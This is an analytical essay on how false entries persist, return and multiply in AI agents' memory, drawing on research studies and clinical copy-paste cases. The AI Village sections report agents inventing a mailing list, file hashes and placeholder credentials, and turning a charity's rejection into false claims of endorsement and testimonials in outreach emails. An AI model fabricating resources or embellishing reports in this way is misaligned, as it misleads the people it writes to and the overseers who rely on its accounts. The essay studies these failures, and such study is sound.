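A better known case from 2025 involves a larger model and an error that nobody planted. Joel Zhang, an independent developer, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro play the video game *Pokémon Blue* on a live stream. A thirsty guard in the game blocks the road until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In a later remake, he wants an item called Tea, which doesn't exist in the original. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that the model decided several times that it needed the Tea, and spent "many, many hours" looking for it or trying to hand it over.

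Such a mistake could be stored in several parts of the agent's memory. Zhang's program replaced the record of recent actions with a summary every 100 turns, and compressed the summaries again every 1,000 turns. The agent also kept a list of goals, with a primary, a secondary and a tertiary one at the top. Google calls it "context poisoning" when false information about the game gets into many of these parts, and notes that it can take a very long time to undo. If the summary is corrected but the goal list still contains the false goal, the error may well return in the next summary.

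The error about the Tea was also hard to disprove, because when the agent searched a building and found nothing, the obvious conclusion was that the Tea was somewhere else. A second copy of Gemini reviewed the game every 25 turns and was supposed to point out hallucinations, but it read the same context as the player, and Google lists this reviewer among the causes of such fixations.

Cleaning the memory might not have been enough either, because the idea probably came from the model's training data and could have returned from there. For a second run, Zhang told the model to play as if it had never seen the game. Google found that this avoided several hallucinations, though it may also have deprived the model of some useful knowledge. The second run took 406.5 hours, compared with 813 for the first, but Zhang had also kept changing the program during the first run, so the time saved can't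 be attributed to the instruction alone.

Later models still have this problem, though perhaps less often. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, based on the notes of a viewer who had watched Claude models play for most of a year, describes how a single wrong assumption in Claude's notes can stall it for days. The viewer found that Opus 4.5 kept better notes than its predecessors and noticed sooner when it was going in circles. It still spent about four days walking around a gym because it had missed a tree it could cut down. It then left, worked on other things for more than 13,000 steps, and found the tree almost immediately when it came back. The viewer may remember the spectacular failures better than the wrong notes that Claude fixed within minutes, so we can't tell from either Pokémon account how long a typical error lasts.

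### Errors that return after a correction

The Tea was hard to disprove, but some errors survive even when the agent can see the evidence against them. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent's memory during one run of a text-based simulation with what the simulation had shown it. The agent rewrote its memory at every step from the previous memory, its last action and the newest observation.

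At one step, the agent's memory listed its location as the bathroom and the contents of a metal pot as an unknown substance. The new observation showed that the agent was in the kitchen and that the pot was empty. When the agent rewrote its memory, it corrected its location but still listed the unknown substance in the pot.

The two claims then developed differently over the following steps, although the agent stayed in the kitchen and the pot stayed empty.

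- **The pot:** The false claim persisted through several updates, even though the agent kept seeing an empty pot. Then the wording became too vague to judge, and finally the claim disappeared. The agent never wrote that the pot was empty.
- **The room:** The claim was correct for a while and then became wrong again.

Choi and colleagues call the first pattern persistence and the second recurrence. They don't count the disappearance of the pot claim as a correction. After such an omission, the agent no longer holds the false belief, but it doesn't know the truth either and may make the same guess again. Anyone who checks memory only for false statements would count both a correction and an omission as a success.

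It isn't clear why the room went wrong again. Errors can return through old records, which *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) calls reproduction. A false entry shapes what the agent does, and the agent later writes a new entry based on the record of those actions.

Choi and colleagues picked this run after the fact because it contained interesting errors, and the agent used a model with only three billion parameters. The run shows that these patterns exist, but not how common they are. Success on the task doesn't show whether they occurred. The same paper tested extra training objectives. The best one raised the agent's scores in two simulated environments, but the tests didn't establish whether its memory had become more accurate.

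### A simple survival model

Suppose each session has the same probability d of finding and permanently removing a given error, regardless of what happened in earlier sessions. The error then survives n sessions with probability (1 − d)^n. Its average lifetime in sessions, including the one that catches it, is 1 + (1 − d) + (1 − d)² + … = 1/d.

If each session has a 5% chance of catching the error (d = 0.05), the error lasts 20 sessions on average. The table compares this with a 20% chance.

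| Sessions | Still in memory, d = 0.05 | Still in memory, d = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% |
| 5 | 77% | 33% |
| 10 | 60% | 11% |
| 20 | 36% | 1% |
| 50 | 8% | less than 0.01% |

If an agent catches 5% of its existing errors in each session, a wrong entry survives for an average of 20 sessions, or almost three weeks at one session a day. If the agent also writes one wrong entry every four sessions, the number of errors in its memory levels off at 0.25 / 0.05 = 5. Doubling the catch rate or halving the rate of new errors would halve that number.

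The 5% is only an illustration. The nearest thing to a measurement is the fall in ordinary answers that Xiao and colleagues found, which is roughly 20% per turn if spread evenly over the conversation. But that figure includes changes of subject as well as real removal, and a turn is much shorter than a session.

The experiments also contradict several of the model's assumptions, most importantly that all errors are equally easy to catch. In the experiment by Xiao and colleagues, errors about the user's preferences lasted longest with Qwen, while errors about plans lasted longest with OLMo. In *MemDoctor*, the language model had to check its own answers without being told which were wrong, and it detected no error in about two thirds of the cases with a planted wrong value.

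Agents may almost never catch some errors in their memory. Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, studied old logs of an agent that ran on GPT-3.5. After each failed attempt at a simulated household task, the agent wrote a note about what had gone wrong and read it before trying again. It wrote notes on 50 tasks. In 16 of them, the notes mostly repeated each other, and none of the 121 notes from those 16 tasks named the correct object. In one task, which was to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine, the agent wrote 14 notes in a row about a tomato and a microwave, although the program showed it the correct task before every attempt.

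The newer GPT-4o mini named the right object every time, so the catch rate depends on the model. It also seems to depend on the feedback. Notes got stuck in this way in 4 of 23 programming problems, where a failed test shows what went wrong. They got stuck in 55 of 67 online shopping tasks, where the agent learned only that it had failed. The wrong notes weren't always what held the agent back, though. When Dixit and colleagues wiped its memory before each attempt, it solved two of the 16 household tasks on the first try, instead of the seventh and eighth, but still failed the other 14.

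Such differences greatly change the forecast. Suppose half of all errors have a 50% chance of being caught in each session and the other half have a 1% chance. The average is 25.5%, and a model that uses this average predicts that only 0.3% of errors will survive 20 sessions. In fact, 41% survive, because about 82% of the hard-to-catch errors remain. An entry may survive many sessions only because the agent has no easy way to check it.

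The catch rate can also fall over time. *Belief Memory* (2026) describes a "self-reinforcing error", in which an agent acts on a stored conclusion and so produces observations that seem to support it. For example, an agent may be unable to reach an online service because it has sent too many requests. If it notes that the service has shut down permanently, it may stop trying and so never see the service working again.

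An agent can also notice an error without removing it from memory, and can even still act on it. In a case from *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), an agent's memory had linked the word "Tuesday" with doubling a number. Given a new arithmetic problem, the agent recognised that the correct answer was 61, but doubled it anyway and answered 122.

Finally, the model assumes that a removed error never returns, but the room error in the KEEPER run did. If a removed error has a probability r of returning in each session, it will be in memory for a share r/(r + d) of sessions in the long run. With d = 0.05 and r = 0.01, that is one session in six.

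## How repeated summarising creates and revives errors

A model that consolidates its memory writes new sentences, so it can turn correct records into a statement that none of them supports. A copied sentence such as "moves all extremities" can go out of date, but its wording doesn't change.

*Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) gives an example from a test set of long conversations. Sharon Brown hopes to set up a sports academy, and a separate passage calls her social network supportive. The model that wrote the memory overstated both points, recording that she is already building the academy and that her network supports the project.

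Liu and Zhao checked 400 such memories, 200 from each of two test sets, against the earlier conversations. About 17% lacked enough support in one set and 21% in the other. They searched only part of each history, so some of these memories may have had support in the rest.

Liu and Zhao also followed memories through repeated consolidation. With the model Gemma-4-31B, the share of memories with altered timing rose from 8% at first to 70% by the fourth round. The share in which a plan or possibility had changed status, for example by being restated as a fact, rose from 16% to 78%. They call these trends descriptive because the mix of memories and some settings also changed between rounds.

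In one test, a model answered questions that depended on a memory slightly better when the memory was distorted than when it was missing. But that model couldn't look anything up, whereas a working agent can search for a fact if it detects that the fact is missing.

### Nineteen puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already solved

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether consolidation does harm even when all its inputs are correct. The study used puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, and the model has to write a program that turns every input grid into its output grid. A typical rule is "keep only the objects inside the frame" or "recolour the largest object". The researchers generated the puzzles themselves, so they knew the right rule for each and could see when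 a stored lesson was wrong.

One experiment used 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The model then wrote lessons from the correct solutions to those puzzles and tried to solve them again with the lessons in its context window. In the one-pass version, it saw all 19 solutions together and wrote its lessons in a single update. In the streamed version, it updated its memory after each puzzle and went through the whole set ten times.

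GPT-5.4 solved 18 of the 19 puzzles with one-pass lessons but only 10 (53%) with streamed lessons. The paper's abstract reports that the model failed 54% of the puzzles, but according to the results, it still solved roughly that share.

The gap was smaller over ten repetitions. The model averaged 70.0% with one-pass lessons and 55.8% with streamed lessons, a difference of about four standard errors. Streaming therefore did hurt performance, but the original fall from 100% probably overstates the harm. The puzzles were chosen because the model had solved them once, and it doesn't solve a puzzle every time, so its score would tend to drop on a second try with or without memory.

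A larger set of 33 puzzles helps to separate the two effects. GPT-5.4 averaged 58.5% on them without memory, 55.1% after one pass of streamed updates and 38.5% after ten. The set includes only puzzles the model could solve without memory, which inflates the no-memory score. This selection doesn't explain the fall from 55.1% to 38.5%, because both figures come from runs with memory.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether prompt length alone explained the model's poor performance. Padding the prompt with other puzzles, up to about 790,000 tokens, lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points. In another test, software that searches for better prompts raised the score with a damaged memory from 47.9% to 66.3%. The prompt it selected instructed the model to treat any stored strategy as a tentative hint and ignore it if it conflicted with the examples.

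According to *RecMem* (2026), many memory systems call a model every turn or every few turns to extract facts and write summaries, even when the conversation contains nothing new.

### Four newer models over 400 updates

A better model might avoid these mistakes, particularly if it can choose what to change in its memory. Zhang and colleagues used OpenCode, a program for running coding agents, to let four newer models inspect, revise and delete anything they had stored. They tested the models on 50 puzzles at intervals during 400 updates.

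| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | After 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four improved and then declined. Their best scores came early, after 32 to 128 updates. But each best score is the highest of several measurements, so luck inflates it and some later decline is expected. GPT-5.5's initial improvement was two percentage points, which is equivalent to one puzzle.

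Comparing the last column with the first avoids the problem of picking the best score. After 400 updates, memory still raised Claude Sonnet 5's score by eight points and made no difference to GLM 5.2, but the other two models scored ten points lower than they had without memory. Prolonged consolidation can therefore do more harm than good for some models.

### Three causes of bad lessons

Zhang and colleagues traced the damage to three kinds of mistake.

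Wrong grouping is an error in which the model combines experiences that don't belong together. In one run, GPT-5.4 stored a wrong lesson even though every solution it had seen was correct. The puzzle's rule was to keep the objects inside a frame and erase everything else. The lesson added two steps: look outside the frame for an object of the same shape, then mark the centre of the matching object inside. The first step resembled one type of puzzle and the second resembled another, but no puzzle in the set combined them.

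GPT-5.4 could tell the six types apart when it was allowed to keep raw examples, but its store included all six only after 71 updates, covering 568 examples. A model that has to write a general lesson after every update must start generalising long before that.

**Lost conditions.** With repeated rewriting, a lesson can lose the conditions that limit when it applies. Zhang and colleagues started with ten good lessons for ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and had the small model GPT-5-nano rewrite them 200 times as new records came in. After 20 rewrites, the memory still recommended the desk lamp specifically for tasks that involve examining an object under a light. After 200, 21 of its 38 lessons began with some version of "always illuminate targets with the desklamp", although only 8 of the 48 test tasks needed a lamp.

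More useful advice had disappeared, such as the tip that the agent can cool an object with the fridge without first putting it inside. Qwen3.5-27B completed 41 of 48 tasks with the original memory, 22 with the final one, and 19 with no memory. A stronger model might have rewritten the lessons more carefully.

A model may **overfit to a narrow stream** of experience, storing the accidental details of similar tasks as if they were part of the method. When the researchers kept feeding in puzzles of a single type, GPT-5.4 continued to solve exact repeats but failed simple variations. Varied tasks can also produce lessons with accidental details. In ALFWorld, a lesson about heating objects came from a varied stream but assumed that the object was a mug and that it went into a cabinet, although these tasks can also end at a countertop or a shelf.

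### Raw records compared with summaries

Zhang and colleagues wanted to find out which part of an update causes the damage, so they restricted what GPT-5.4 could see or change as it worked through a stream of correct solutions. They then tested it on new puzzles of the same types.

| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite old lessons (the default) | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
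| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the correct solutions and write no lessons | 76.6% |

The model scored 38.6% without memory. Lessons accumulated over 400 updates raised its score by less than five points, while the solutions behind those lessons raised it by 38 points.

The table only loosely supports the researchers' claim that rewriting in place is the most damaging step. Banning rewriting gained 6.8 points, no more than the default's standard deviation across ten runs. Hiding the old lessons as well gained another 20. This suggests that the model did much of the damage by fitting new solutions into mistaken old lessons. When it received eight solutions per update instead of one, hiding the old lessons no longer helped, perhaps because mistakes had fewer updates in which to spread.

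Even with the old lessons hidden, the model scored 6.6 points lower than it did with the solutions themselves. Those lessons had not been rewritten, so the first summary must already have lost something useful.

Records also did well in ALFWorld, where GPT-5.4-mini completed 91% of tasks with records of earlier attempts in its context window, compared with 57% to 75% using three published consolidation methods. Results were more mixed on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated phone apps. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% with one of the consolidation methods and 66% with all the records.

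In these two environments, a model had already summarised each attempt separately, so the records weren't strictly raw. The ALFWorld result is therefore evidence against merging attempts into general lessons, rather than against summarising itself.

### How an error returns after deletion

An agent can also bring back a wrong rule that somebody has removed, if it writes new rules from records of what it did under the old one. An invented example shows the steps of this cycle, the reproduction described in *More Memory, Worse Agents*:

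1. An agent stores the rule "Microwaves are kept in cabinets, so search those first."
2. Its next task is to heat an egg. It opens six cabinets, then finds the microwave on the counter and finishes the job.
3. The program saves a log of the task and marks it as a success.
4. Somebody notices the bad rule and deletes it, but keeps the log.
5. The agent later summarises its successful tasks. It sees that it opened the cabinets before heating the egg, and writes "Check the cabinets before using the microwave."

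The log accurately records that the agent opened those cabinets, but it doesn't show that the agent did so because of a rule that no longer exists.

The paper splits the risk into three probabilities. Let q be the probability that the records chosen for a summary include one made under a bad rule. Let α be the probability that the new rule is bad in that case, and η the probability that the system then stores it. The probability that one round of summarising adds a bad rule with this kind of ancestry is

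q × α × η.

If q = 0.5, α = 0.4 and η = 0.5, this happens in one round out of ten. Deleting the original rule leaves the old logs in place, so q may stay the same. The system can still break the cycle by leaving those logs out of the summary (q = 0) or by rejecting the new rule (η = 0).

The evidence that bad rules lead to more bad rules is only correlational. The researchers flagged a rule as bad if tasks that used it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than tasks that didn't. In most of the six settings they examined, rules written from logs made under flagged rules were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points.

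Hard tasks could produce the same pattern. If an agent retrieves certain rules mainly for hard tasks, those rules will look bad. Logs of those tasks then lead to more rules about hard tasks, which look bad for the same reason. The paper also doesn't give the number of rules in each group, so the 55-point gap may be based on very few cases.

Zhang and colleagues directly observed the last part of the cycle, in which a model turns its own mistakes into a rule. In one run, they had GPT-5.4 draw lessons from its failed attempts as well as its successes, hoping that it would discard bad strategies. Instead, it explained a line that kept appearing in its failed programs by describing a puzzle type that didn't exist, in which parts of letter-like shapes slide sideways. At the end of the run, two of its five lessons described this type. There is no sign that an earlier rule had caused the mistakes.

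### Discarding advice after each task

*More Memory, Worse Agents* also proposes a design called Anti-Persistence, which keeps the raw records and discards the conclusions. Before each task, the agent retrieves records of similar tasks. It either reads them directly or has a model turn them into temporary advice, such as an overall plan or a list of mistakes to avoid. A selector chooses between these options based on what worked for similar tasks, with a small penalty for options that need an extra model call. After the task, the agent deletes any advice and saves a record of the new attempt.

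The researchers compared four designs across three models and three simulated environments (household tasks, online shopping and school science). These are the average success rates on new tasks after ten rounds of updates:

| What the agent stores | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw records, with temporary advice (Anti-Persistence) | 59.9% |
| Raw records only | 53.5% |
| Records and rules | 49.3% |
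| Rules only | 49.0% |

Adding stored rules to the raw records lowered the average by about four points and made results worse in seven of the nine combinations. Neither Anti-Persistence nor the plain-records design stores any rules, so the 6.4-point lead of Anti-Persistence presumably comes from its temporary advice and selector. Summarising can therefore help, at least when a model does it for one task with the original records in view.

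A more direct test used the same kind of advice in both versions and changed only whether the agent kept it.

| Model and environment | Advice discarded | Advice stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household tasks | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Discarding was better in all four cases, though the difference was small for Qwen on household tasks. The test can't show how much of the harm came from reproduction, because an agent that stores bad advice also reads it again directly.

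Reading stored rules directly may explain much of the harm. In a separate shopping test, GPT-5.5 screened newly written rules, and the researchers gave the approved ones to an Anti-Persistence agent as a fixed store. The agent's success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. Because the store was fixed, some of the approved rules were probably bad advice for the tasks that followed. The test was small and had no error bars.

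Anti-Persistence doesn't rule out errors being reproduced either. Bad temporary advice still affects what the agent does, and the record of those actions is still available when the next piece of advice is produced.

### Why rewriting both removes and creates errors

Xiao and colleagues found that a planted error faded as the model rewrote its memory. They followed a single false statement, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured whether the memory was still useful. These seemingly conflicting findings are compatible if rewriting loses true and false statements alike.

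Suppose a memory contains 95 true statements and 5 false ones, and each rewrite has a 95% chance of keeping any given statement. After 20 rewrites, about 34 true statements and 2 false ones remain. Any particular false statement has probably disappeared, but so have most of the true ones. The share of false statements is still 5%, and every new mistake the model makes while rewriting increases it.

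Real models are more selective than this, but not always in a helpful way. In *Can an LLM dream?* (2026), an agent rewrote its text memory every night. With clean input, the rewrite lowered the agent's accuracy on questions about earlier conversations by 8 points. The loss was 14 points when random text replaced 40% of the input, and 21 points when that 40% contained plausible wrong details instead.

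The model easily recognised the random text as out of place. In one run, it wrote 112 notes marking material as corrupted, although nobody had told it to expect any. When the input contained wrong details instead of random text, it wrote only one such note. For many questions, the answer appeared several times in the input, and at least one copy was intact. The agent answered 79% of these questions correctly when the other copies were random text, but only 40% when they contained wrong details. When rewriting, the model thus removed obvious nonsense well but often kept a believable error instead of the correct detail.

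The error that Xiao and colleagues planted was also believable, so the model probably dropped it for some reason other than detecting that it was false. An error that stays relevant to the agent's work might not fade in the same way.

### The case for summarising

An agent can't keep reading all its raw records, because they grow without limit. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, 400 puzzles with their solutions took up about 250,000 tokens. At that rate, an agent that solved 100 puzzles a day would fill a context window of a million tokens in 16 days, and the log of a real software project is much longer than a puzzle. Zhang and colleagues accept that agents will eventually need to summarise. Most of their comparisons favoured raw records, but in a setting where all the records still fitted into the prompt.

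An agent can search its records instead of reading them all, but it then depends on finding the right ones. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Qwen3-Coder-Next did best on household tasks when it retrieved five records per task (96.0%). It did worse with one (86.0%) and with ten (91.3%), where the additional records may have been less relevant.

A good summary can also help a lot. In the same paper's test of carefully written rules on 30 AppWorld tasks, the success rate was 23% without rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with incorrect ones. The correct rules helped far more than the incorrect ones hurt, though the three-point loss amounts to only one task.

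An agent's accuracy depends largely on how often it summarises and how much it leaves out. In the puzzle experiment, GPT-5.4 scored 43.2% when it had to consolidate after every solution and 59.0% when it received 32 solutions at a time, which made it easier to see which ones belonged together. It scored 76.6% when it used the solutions themselves instead of summaries.

*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes the effect of making a summary too short. A model asked to reduce an agent's experience to a small set of highly relevant rules produced 12 that read well. Those rules improved DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate by 2.9 points, while the full set of 191 guidelines improved it by 9.5. Most of the difference came from 144 guidelines that each rested on a single experience. Summarisers tend to drop such guidelines as unimportant. Using the full set didn't help every model, and GLM-5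 gained nothing from its 72 guidelines.

*Use and Disuse* (2026) tries to shorten memory without losing such details. Its consolidation prompt separates the story of what the agent did from the knowledge it gained. With each rewrite, the model shortens the story but must keep all the knowledge. It may merge identical items or revise one in light of a later statement, but it doesn't reconsider whether an item is worth keeping. This should preserve rare lessons and their conditions, but it would also preserve a false item until a later statement contradicted it.

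## When repetition is mistaken for confirmation

Copying and rewriting can both leave one claim in many places. A doctor or an agent who keeps meeting it may decide that it must be well established, by reasoning like this:

1. The claim appears many times in the record.
2. Each appearance is evidence that the claim is true.
3. So the claim is well supported.

It is a mistake to count every appearance of a claim as evidence for it. A statement supports a claim only if its author would have been less likely to write it if the claim were false. A resident who copies "moves all extremities" from yesterday's note without examining the patient would write the same words even if the patient could no longer move his legs.

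### Eight observations and eight copies

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, shows how much difference this makes. In terms of odds, it is

odds after the evidence = odds before it × the likelihood ratio of each observation.

An observation's likelihood ratio is its probability if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the observations are independent, which here means that one observer's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

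Suppose eight doctors examine a patient's legs separately. Each has a 75% chance of writing "moves legs" if the patient can move them and a 25% chance if not, so each "moves legs" note favours the claim 3 to 1. (Real doctors are more accurate, but these numbers are easy to follow.) Starting from even odds, eight "moves legs" notes give odds of 3⁸ = 6,561 to 1, a probability of about 99.98%.

Now suppose one doctor examines him and the other seven copy her sentence. They would have copied it whether or not it was correct, so each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1. The odds are 3 × 1⁷ = 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. A reader who treats the copies as independent observations overstates the odds by a factor of 3⁷, or 2,187.

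Readers often can't tell which notes are copies, but even a slight suspicion that some are should change their conclusion. The table gives the odds that a claim is true after eight notes agree on it, for different prior probabilities that the last seven are copies.

| Chance that the last seven notes are copies | Odds that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6,561 to 1 |
| 1% | 42 to 1 |
| 10% | 6.6 to 1 |
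| 50% | 3.4 to 1 |
| 100% | 3 to 1 |

The odds fall this fast because eight doctors working independently have only about one chance in 65,000 of all making the same mistake. If the claim is false, eight matching notes almost certainly come from copying. Different signatures don't rule this out, since clinicians often copy text from a colleague's note.

### The contact list that never existed

In spring 2025, the agents in the AI Village were organising an event for 100 people to celebrate *Resonance*, a story the agents had written. According to AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event*, OpenAI's o3 had already made up a budget and a phone, and then made up a mailing list of 93 people.

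o3 told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look up the list. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". All four agents then tried to recover the contacts for four days. Several people told them, more than once, that the file had never existed, and the agents went on searching. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the helpdesk. Sonnet's version also had three event venues. After four days, the agents accepted that there had never been a list.

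The agents had come to believe that their signup form had received responses and lost them. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025) quotes an organiser telling them that one agent had probably hallucinated this "and then you all recorded it to your memory". The page also describes o3 reporting SHA-256 hashes, which are fingerprints computed from a file's contents, for files that weren't there. According to the page's summary, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote and which carries a warning about possible inaccuracies, the agents mentioned the list ten days before the organiser's message, so the belief may have lasted longer than the four-day search.

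An agent reviewing the evidence would have found o3's statement, an empty file with a matching name, entries in several memories and a long record of searching, but none of the agents had ever seen the list. The empty file is the most misleading item. It looks like physical evidence, but it exists only because Sonnet misunderstood o3.

o3's original statement deserved little weight too. In Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* (2025), an account of false statements by Village agents, o3 gets stuck creating a Twitter account and proposes a made-up name and password as placeholders. Tekofsky suspects that o3 later forgets such data is fake when it compresses its memory. She found this habit to be much more common in o3 than in the other models, but gives no figures.

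Miscounting copies also makes a correction look too weak. Suppose an organiser who can see the form writes that there is no list, and he is 100 times more likely to write this if there is no list than if there is one. An agent that has counted eight mentions as eight separate observations, each favouring the list's existence by 3 to 1, would still believe in the list by about 66 to 1, while an agent that has counted them as one observation would reject it by about 33 to 1. Models don't necessarily do this calculation, but repeated notes can outweigh a correction in a similar way. Tekofsky's *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* (2025) describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded its own misclicks as faults in the interface and came to expect more faults. If a person then explains that the interface works, the agent's memory would contain that one line and, say, 38 reports of errors.

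Each of Gemini's reports described a new failed click rather than copying an earlier report. But a click fails whether the agent misses the button or the button is broken, so even 38 failures wouldn't be evidence of a fault rather than a misclick. When the agents later tried to reproduce the bugs they had reported, 48% didn't recur, according to AI Digest.

The agents had some reason to distrust corrections. Until August 2025, any viewer could post in their group chat, and Binksmith admits that some did so to troll the agents. That is a good reason to check a stranger's message, but a weak one for ignoring an organiser who could look at the form.

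### How a rejection became an endorsement

In October 2025, the organisers asked the agents to reduce global poverty. Claude Opus 4.1 built a web tool that tells people which benefits they may qualify for, and the Claude models emailed charities to promote it. Only Heifer International, an anti-poverty charity, answered. According to Tekofsky, two of its representatives explicitly declined, one writing to Opus 4.1 and the other to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

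Opus 4.1 understood Heifer's rejection, but Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that the polite reply "shows they read and reviewed our tool". Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and called this "social proof". Kozobarich reports that the agents then stored the supposed validation as something to include in all future outreach. The claim grew over dozens of emails.

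| Agent | What it told other organisations about Heifer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Heifer found the tool "valuable" and had tested how fast it loads (o3 had done this) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Heifer's senior director had tested the tool |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Heifer had fully adopted it, and one or two other charities were about to start |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Heifer had "highlighted its potential for addiction recovery programs" |
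| Claude Opus 4.1 | Heifer had validated it and was "deploying globally" |

The agents had two real observations, and both counted against an endorsement. Kozobarich thinks the rejection was probably automated. If so, the two replies may amount to only one observation, and it's possible that nobody at Heifer looked at the tool.

A correct entry in memory didn't prevent the error. Every prompt included Opus 4.1's memory, which held both the rejection and Sonnet's claim of social proof, but Opus still wrote that Heifer had validated the tool. Tekofsky calls this "doublethink".

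The stored claim can't explain all of the exaggeration, though. A few weeks later, the same models promoted a puzzle game without a false endorsement in memory. Most of their emails were accurate at first, but after five or ten they began to invent users and testimonials. The models seem to embellish promotional emails even without a stored false claim, and the entry about Heifer gave them a claim to exaggerate. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, sent seven emails, all truthful.

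The claim also reached the project's public history. AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025) describes Heifer as having "at least reviewed the screener", although Tekofsky, who quotes from the correspondence, says it hadn't. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which first drew the false conclusion, also wrote this summary. Someone who found the claim both in an agent's memory and on the organisers' website could easily mistake them for independent sources.

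Both stories come from observing 2025 models in one project. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* describes the Village as "an existence proof, not a controlled experiment". The Village ran one instance of each model with one memory, so nobody knows what the same models would have done without the false entries. Tekofsky estimates that every agent lost more than eight hours to the contact list. She also found that models from late 2025 did better, and that GPT-5.2 had not shown o3's tendency to invent resources.

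A case from August 2026 suggests that newer models can still mistake a count for confirmation. *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, by a viewer called floomf2653, reconstructs how agents numbered suspected manipulation attempts as instances of "Pattern 14". Claude Opus 4.6 had taken a loan on a prediction market, and after someone broke into its account, other users pressed it to repay. Many of them had money at stake and simply wanted the loan repaid, but the agents added their requests to the count. GLM-5.2 filed one as instance 58. The next day, Claude Opus 4.5 found a message it had sent itself but didn't remember, and suspected a hack. The supposed impersonation became instance 66. This is one viewer's interpretation of the recordings, but it shows how a growing count can reflect the way agents classify events rather than what happened.

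### A physical examination that became a blood clot

The misread "PE" in Hirschtick's case had an even longer history. The patient was a 78-year-old man with chest pain. When the emergency physician went to explain why he was ordering a CT scan, the man said he had never had a clot or taken blood thinners.

The physician went back through the record and found the diagnosis repeated over several years, including in the problem list, a separate summary of a patient's conditions. But in the earliest entry, almost a decade old, "PE" clearly meant "physical examination". Someone had probably pasted the letters under "past medical history" by mistake, and others had carried them forward. As with the contact list, no observation supported the repeated statements.

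The physician corrected the record, but Hirschtick wasn't sure the correction would last. The diagnosis had been "confirmed numerous times" and "debunked only once", so a later doctor might go with the majority.

It is unclear whether the man had the scan. Hirschtick reports only that the physician ordered it. Dean, retelling the case six years later, says the patient received it. Both publications mention the scan, but they draw on a single original account, which doesn't establish whether it was done.

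Doctors call the wider problem diagnosis momentum. Tufts Medicine defines it as the tendency of a diagnostic label to become "stickier and stickier" as it passes between patients, paramedics, nurses and physicians. A label can gain momentum through a copied diagnosis or a spoken handover. The case report *Functional Neurological Symptom Disorder Obscured by Incomplete Diagnostic Communication* describes clinicians who suspected that a patient's immune system was attacking a network of nerves. They continued to treat this with high-dose steroids while the diagnosis was still only a suspicion, though the patient had no recorded side effects. The report attributes the momentum of such tentative labels to later clinicians' trust in earlier specialist work.

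Experiments give less support to the idea that a suggested diagnosis overrides a doctor's judgement. In *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners’ referral question impact diagnostic reasoning* (2022), Staal, Speelman and colleagues gave medical interns six invented referral letters. Two letters suggested the correct diagnosis, two suggested a plausible wrong one, and two suggested none. The main analysis covered 39 interns.

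| Suggestion in the letter | Average accuracy (0 to 1) | Alternative diagnoses considered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 1.85 |
| Correct | 0.57 | 1.52 |
| Wrong | 0.51 | 1.42 |

The differences in accuracy were no larger than chance could explain, and confidence hardly changed. But interns considered fewer alternatives after any suggestion, which could matter later if the patient's condition no longer fits the label. Staal and colleagues cite earlier work in which wrong information did mislead doctors, and suggest that beginners may reason more deliberately than experienced physicians. Diagnosis momentum is therefore a plausible explanation for cases like the "PE" patient's, but this experiment can't show how much each further repetition adds, because each letter contained at most one suggestion from one doctor.

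### What a second reader adds

A second reader adds evidence by checking the note against an independent source. *Copy and Paste* (Hersh, 2007) gives the original account of the chemotherapy patient whose planned heparin nobody ordered. An intern copied the plan on four consecutive days, and each day a resident and an attending also signed the note. Apparently none of the three compared it with the medication log, which would have shown that she had received no heparin.

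Ten people reading the same log provide less evidence than ten independent observations. Each extra reader guards against misreading, but all of them would repeat a mistake in the log itself. If such a log is wrong in one case out of 100, adding readers can't raise the odds that it is right much above 99 to 1.

Hirschtick suggests that a doctor who copies a medical history should add a dated line stating that she reviewed it with the patient. The next reader can then see that a check took place. But a colleague can copy that line too, so its date should match the note's.

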